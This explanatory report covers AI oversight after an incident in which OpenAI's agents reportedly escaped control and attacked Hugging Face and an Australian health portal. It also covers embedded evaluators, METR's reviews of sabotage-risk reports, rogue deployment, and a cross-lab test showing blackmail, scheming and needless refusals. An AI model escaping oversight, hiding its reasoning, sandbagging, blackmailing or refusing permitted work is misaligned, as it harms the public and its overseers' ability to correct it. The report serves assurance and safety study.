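On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance.

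In its lawsuit, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office counts at least 80 incidents and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

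OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its published reports, its notifications to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he alleges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

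"Knowingly" may be difficult to prove. OpenAI admits that some staff saw early signs of trouble, but says the signs' significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents. Internal emails and incident records could support or undermine that account, and a court can order a company to produce documents it would not show an assessor.

### What insiders do better

The incidents also show why companies should keep checking themselves. OpenAI told Australia's inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to help search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. An outside assessor would need OpenAI's logs, and probably its computers,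 to run the same search.

Victims often cannot detect these breaches themselves. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed its models either. Hugging Face, however, detected and stopped its attackers before OpenAI realised who they were.

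Insiders can also act quickly because they know how the systems work, can read an agent's reasoning as it appears and can stop a run without negotiating access first. Anthropic halted its cyber tests two days after OpenAI's announcement and, knowing from that disclosure what to look for, found all three of its own incidents the next day.

Testers outside the companies make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after staff deliberately gave it internet access for a cyber test.

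Companies' findings give little indication of what they missed. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of a government website there. The search may have been thorough, but nobody outside the company can tell how many breaches it would have caught. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in November, when it gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. It said they might "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

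## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A company that searches its own records has trouble showing what it overlooked. Outsiders can help by asking questions that the staff did not think of or preferred not to ask. METR has done this at Anthropic since 2025, first by reviewing the company's written risk assessments and later by sending its own people to work in the company's offices.

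### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The first review covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft and a critique of it by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also shared samples from its behaviour tests and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold.

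METR listed ten assumptions on which its assessment would rest and asked Anthropic to confirm them. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose during training. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could catch misstatements. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, though one employee is unlikely to be able to confirm all ten assumptions.

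In a follow-up question, METR asked Anthropic how strongly training had pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic at first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence, already inside the company, that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that a model never writes down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning.

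Anthropic addressed many of METR's comments before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. These changes improved the report, but they also meant METR was judging a text it had helped revise. For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the original and the revision separately, and the second review lists the issues METR dropped after Anthropic's changes.

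Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* identified significant problems with the reasoning. The reviewers were uncertain whether Anthropic's behaviour tests would have exposed a model that was hiding bad goals, because the model could probably tell that the scenarios were artificial. They also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic told them privately that one of its experiments had methodological faults, which had probably made the model look better at covert tasks, and so more dangerous, than it was. METR took this as a sign that other experiments might contain faults nobody had noticed.

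METR also objected to Anthropic's main evidence about the model's abilities, a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none believed that anyone could turn the model into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their minds after the company followed up with them. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

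The reviewers were more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A review completed before release could not have used that evidence.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of another Anthropic argument, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results. The most important finding was that Anthropic had not made its case, since METR would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

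METR's reviews of the sabotage reports also covered the redactions. METR examined how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In 2025 METR found the cuts small and justified, and persuaded Anthropic to publish more about the differences between its models. In 2026 it reviewed five cuts individually. It would have labelled one differently and thought part of another could be public, but the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions. Checking redactions is among the most useful things an outside reviewer does, because ordinary readers cannot do it themselves.

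Confidentiality agreements also let Anthropic check both reviews before publication, and in 2026 it could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no changes to the first, and METR reworded one minor point in the second. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

### Four companies in one assessment

A review of a company's report starts from the company's own argument, but METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR asked whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

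Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. Because METR assessed companies rather than new products, it could examine internal deployment without waiting for a release.

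METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the joint report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

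The terms weakened the report in other ways. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved its information for publication, so readers cannot know whether another developer joined and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator could not learn from the report which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

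### From reviewing documents to working on site

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

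The agreement excluded the causes of the agents' behaviour from the investigation. The three investigators also could not run the internal model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the attack, did most of this work. Despite these limits, the investigators reached a different view from OpenAI's of what the agents in the attack had been trying to do.

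METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They found weaknesses OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

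Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, CNA reported on 15 October. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four organisations have quite different jobs.

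Apollo's work is closest to an audit in the strict sense, because it starts from stated claims. Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training.

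Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce sets out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Access | Contact with employees | Redaction rights | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | Sensitive information; assessors could not disclose the cuts on their own | Unclear |
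| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | Unclear | Internal tools and systems, as for Anthropic's risk teams | Unclear | A limited list, such as customer data and some details of model design | METR, on risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff approved by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Four claims set in advance |
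| METR at OpenAI, from November | Unclear | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Confidential information | METR, within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Unclear | 6 weeks | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Transluce, within OpenAI's alignment tests |
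| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Unclear | Unclear | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information | Unclear |

Some of these terms let readers know when OpenAI has refused a request, and roughly what information is missing as a result. Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

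The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a company's most advanced internal model may be the one that matters most. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, but the public will hear only about models OpenAI has released.

### When the evidence disappears

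METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how much redactions can remove. Anthropic describes this project as separate from the embedded team. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

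Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from public models. It was higher than the 1.7 times acceleration given in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that, in informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers, which insiders might have found persuasive, as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

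Anthropic then used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason has some merit, since faster development elsewhere would increase the risk METR was measuring. But the redactions leave readers relying mostly on METR's reputation, and METR itself says they have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

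METR's estimate is close to the doubling in the speed of AI progress that can trigger a compulsory outside review under Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold for acceleration. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR's estimate has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't narrow that range without the evidence Anthropic removed.

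### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators, who would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, many safety researchers said it had fallen far short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

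The restrictions on conversations could keep assessors from finding the kind of evidence earlier investigations needed. In the Hugging Face case, on-call staff had seen signs of trouble whose importance their leaders had not grasped. An assessor who can speak only to people on an approved list might never meet such staff. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to complain about the company.

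OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, as ITPro quotes it, OpenAI also offers some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

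This defends the programme more than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz reads as a possible retreat from the stronger pledge. He still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to go this far.

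OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution. Developers fear that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to a competitor, and the same few organisations now work for several developers. METR, for instance, has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic faces the same risk and gave six METR employees wider access a month earlier, so a developer can evidently accept more exposure than OpenAI did.

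### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

In early October, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while it was negotiating with outside assessors. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

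Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gives a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged it to keep working with outside researchers and said that news of their dismissals was discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

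OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered, but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it agreed with the letter that models need to stay monitorable, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It announced those contracts five weeks later, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to drop METR did not come true.

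The public evidence does not show who is right. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. That may be true, and a company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But a researcher whose job includes briefing assessors has to decide every day how much to reveal, and colleagues who saw these dismissals cannot tell how much was permitted.

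Clear written rules about what staff may share would protect both sides. OpenAI's list of approved employees partly serves this purpose, because the people on it know that they may talk, but it also lets OpenAI choose which employees evaluators hear from.

### Payment and independence

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR estimated that the AI analysis for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's prices. Transluce and its staff take no payment for their pilot either, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace.

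Goodfire is less clearly independent. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is hard to call Goodfire disinterested when its client recently tried to buy it.

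Refusing money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still need access to frontier models, and the companies decide who gets it. METR's admission about its relations with the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report shows how this can influence an unpaid assessor. A financial auditor can also lose a client by being too strict. But the law requires listed companies to hire another, whereas a developer that falls out with METR could stop inviting evaluators.

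An evaluator that publishes one report without developers' approval may still need approval for the next. The four companies had no right to approve METR's joint report in May. In June, however, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

Transluce's agreement contains a better safeguard. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Schuett wanted internal auditors to give the board a source of information that executives do not control. An embedded assessor that can go to the board could do much the same, at least on the narrow subject it examines.

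### Where these arrangements fall on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues call their four degrees of assurance AI Assurance Levels. The placements below are judgements based on the published terms.

| Level | What the auditor needs | Closest arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited assurance) | Weeks or months, and mainly what the company supplies | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports; the Frontier Risk Report; METR and Redwood's monitoring review; Transluce's pilot |
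| 2 (moderate assurance) | Months at least, with internal documents, interviews and deeper access | METR's embedded team at Anthropic; Apollo at OpenAI, for its four claims |
| 3 | Evidence that deliberate deception could not easily distort | None |
| 4 | The same, with continuous verification | None |

METR and Redwood had unusually deep access when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, but they had three weeks and looked at a single system. Apollo's four months and access to training records could justify more confidence, although OpenAI's control over interviews weakens the case for it. METR's team at Anthropic best fits the second level, provided it stays long enough to use its access. The Hugging Face investigation does not fit the scale well, because its purpose was to reconstruct one event, not to check a company's claims about its safeguards. Goodfire's work does not fit either, because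 it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers.

To reach the third level, an assessor would need evidence that the company had no chance to select, such as the sample that the auditor in the invented example drew from the system logs herself. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for each additional record, and Apollo needs OpenAI's permission to speak to anyone not on the list. If OpenAI wanted to hide something, it could start by refusing those requests on security grounds. Transluce and Apollo could report the refusal, but they would not know the real reason for it.

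## Competitors testing each other's models and sharing safety information

Outside evaluators, including competitors, need a developer's permission to see anything that ordinary customers cannot. But competitors already have experienced testers, plenty of computing power and their own tests. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August.

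### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to the public. Each company reached the other's models through the API, the interface for outside programmers, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not block the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, because it could not see that reasoning in OpenAI's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and its report quotes several passages.

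For its main test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 that lacked the usual refusals. This version played the user and improvised scenarios from 250 starting instructions. The scores are averages across about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also did the scoring, usually with no indication of which model it was judging.

OpenAI (2025) mostly ran its existing tests with few changes. In one, testers gave a model a secret password and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Another tested for scheming, which here means breaking a rule or promise and then lying about it. This test had 13 scenarios, including an impossible programming task, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times.

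| Test | Tester | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or the Claude models | Some of the filters that protect customers were off |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
| Chance to blackmail someone | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
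| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | Models can normally look things up |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies | OpenAI had designed most scenarios to trip up its own smaller models |

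Anthropic concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in every other model, including both of its own. When their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs, often after a simple request.

Both companies warned readers not to rank the models by these numbers. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's tests put its own models at a disadvantage because people had found many of the attacks by trying them on those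 models. Claude's good scores partly reflect the lack of attacks tailored to it.

The scheming test also had too few runs to rule out rare failures. A model that never schemes in 100 runs of a scenario could still scheme about 3% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for clean results.

### Whether the exercise changed anything

In their reports, neither company attributes a change in its models to the other's findings. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on its predecessors on misuse and sycophancy. But it launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests, and said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1.

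The exercise had a clearer effect on the tests. Anthropic said it had found many ways to improve its evaluations. OpenAI valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as ones where a model might report its operator to the press, because they covered situations OpenAI did not prioritise in its own testing.

There is no clear public sign of a second round. OpenAI discussed how to make "future iterations" easier, but Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. These exercises take a lot of organising, and the testers have to work with unfamiliar models. Anthropic thought publishing its test materials would help more people for less effort. That is probably true, but a developer that runs a published test on its own model still chooses which results to release.

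### What a competitor can and cannot check

A competitor brings different methods and earns nothing from selling the model it tests. It therefore avoids the developer's conflict of interest, but it has others. It may gain customers if its rival's model looks dangerous. It may also be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, particularly when the two companies exchange results before publication, as Anthropic and OpenAI did to avoid misunderstandings.

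Some findings in 2025 went against the tester's commercial interest, and these deserve more trust than findings that favor the tester's own company. Anthropic praised o3. OpenAI's automated scoring showed Claude doing slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting one set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's staff read many of the transcripts and concluded that most of the difference came from scoring errors. The choice of tests could still be biased, because each company decided which ones to run.

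A competitor's test is most useful for checking claims about a model's properties, one of the four kinds of claim in an audit. In the exercise, GPT-4.1 gave instructions for turning a biological agent into a weapon, which would disprove a claim that the model always refuses such requests. The exercise showed less about OpenAI's controls, because some of the filters were off. It could not show whether either company had followed its own safety framework or made a sound decision to release its models.

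To check those claims, Anthropic would have needed OpenAI's training records, internal models and minutes of release meetings. METR obtained internal models and non-public information from four developers for its Frontier Risk Report, but few companies would show such things to a rival. The models in the exercise had also been on sale for weeks or months, so no release depended on the results. Anthropic did not get to test GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to launch.

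### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn one another about problems they have found. The main organisation for this is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying and had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Some members own stakes in their competitors. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, as the commentator aicentral notes in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

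In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling its scope and legal protections. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
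- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A company might share the methods of a particular group of attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models. The agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic decides whether to share the jailbreak. If it does, the Forum provides a confidential channel to the people at the other companies who work on such problems. Before the announcement, the Forum tested this kind of notification by helping to brief researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

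OpenAI could then try the jailbreak on its own models, block it and add it to future tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including safety research, incident planning and creating training data to close a known safety gap. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a member should not use what it learns to build a more capable product.

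The Forum's public descriptions include no deadline for sharing, no duty to act on a warning, and no account of who checks that recipients keep to the permitted uses. An internal auditor at a member company could check part of this by sampling serious vulnerabilities from the company's own records, seeing which ones it had shared, and asking why it had not shared the others.

### What members have shared

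In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared details of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that were not members.

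The update does not give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a company fixed because of one. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example. Some secrecy is necessary, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them and how many led to a fix. Without such figures, outsiders can rely only on statements from the Forum, which its members support.

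The best-documented use of the channel is to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's. In April 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, described the three companies using the Forum for this purpose. Distillation is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, US officials have estimated that it also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to share this kind of information, but they have much less reason to tell competitors about their own mistakes.

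### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. The last row of this table applies the distinction to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn about risks and prevent harm | To inform an authority | To contain the harm and recover |
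| Timing | Continuous, often before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Participants | Companies, researchers and governments | Usually a company and a regulator | The company's own teams, with outside help if necessary |
| Summer 2026 | No public record of a warning through the Forum | OpenAI notified EU authorities | OpenAI shut down an internal service that its agents had taken over |

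The distinction matters most for near misses. According to the brief, these often fall below the threshold for a formal report, and companies should normally share them voluntarily. The brief warns that companies will share fewer near misses if sharing one also triggers a legal duty to report it. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would themselves have to submit more reports if the threshold were lower.

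The brief also calls for reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. A company could still send a short notice at once and its analysis later. OpenAI's four-week delay in reporting the Medicare breach shows why early notice is important.

### Whether the Forum carried a warning in summer 2026

OpenAI had information to share by the June alert, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Forum's categories cover model autonomy and cyberattacks, so a warning would have fallen within the agreement.

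No public record shows that OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, an organisation that agents had attacked, and government evaluators. The Forum is not on that list. Members could still have exchanged warnings without the public knowing, because the Forum's channel is confidential.

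Anthropic looked for breaches of its own only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it had not received a useful warning before then. If OpenAI had described its escaped agents to other developers after the June alert, Anthropic could have started looking almost four weeks earlier.

A sharing agreement would not have been enough by itself, though. OpenAI's own staff and leaders missed the significance of the early signs, and a company cannot warn others about a danger it has not recognised. Members could address this by agreeing to report certain events automatically, such as any case in which a model leaves its test environment, before anyone decides how much the event matters.

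### How competition law limits cooperation

Rivals that cooperate on safety could break competition law if what they do together also reduces competition between them. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans combinations in restraint of trade.

Sharing technical details of attacks carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output or strategic plans. Information about jailbreaks fits this description well. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is riskier, because a company that warns rivals about an unreleased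 model's abilities also tells them how far its next product has progressed.

Common safety standards carry more risk. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. This may soon become a practical problem. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety measures. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers.

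An agreement to slow development would be the hardest to defend. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such a deal could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it. In October 2026, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

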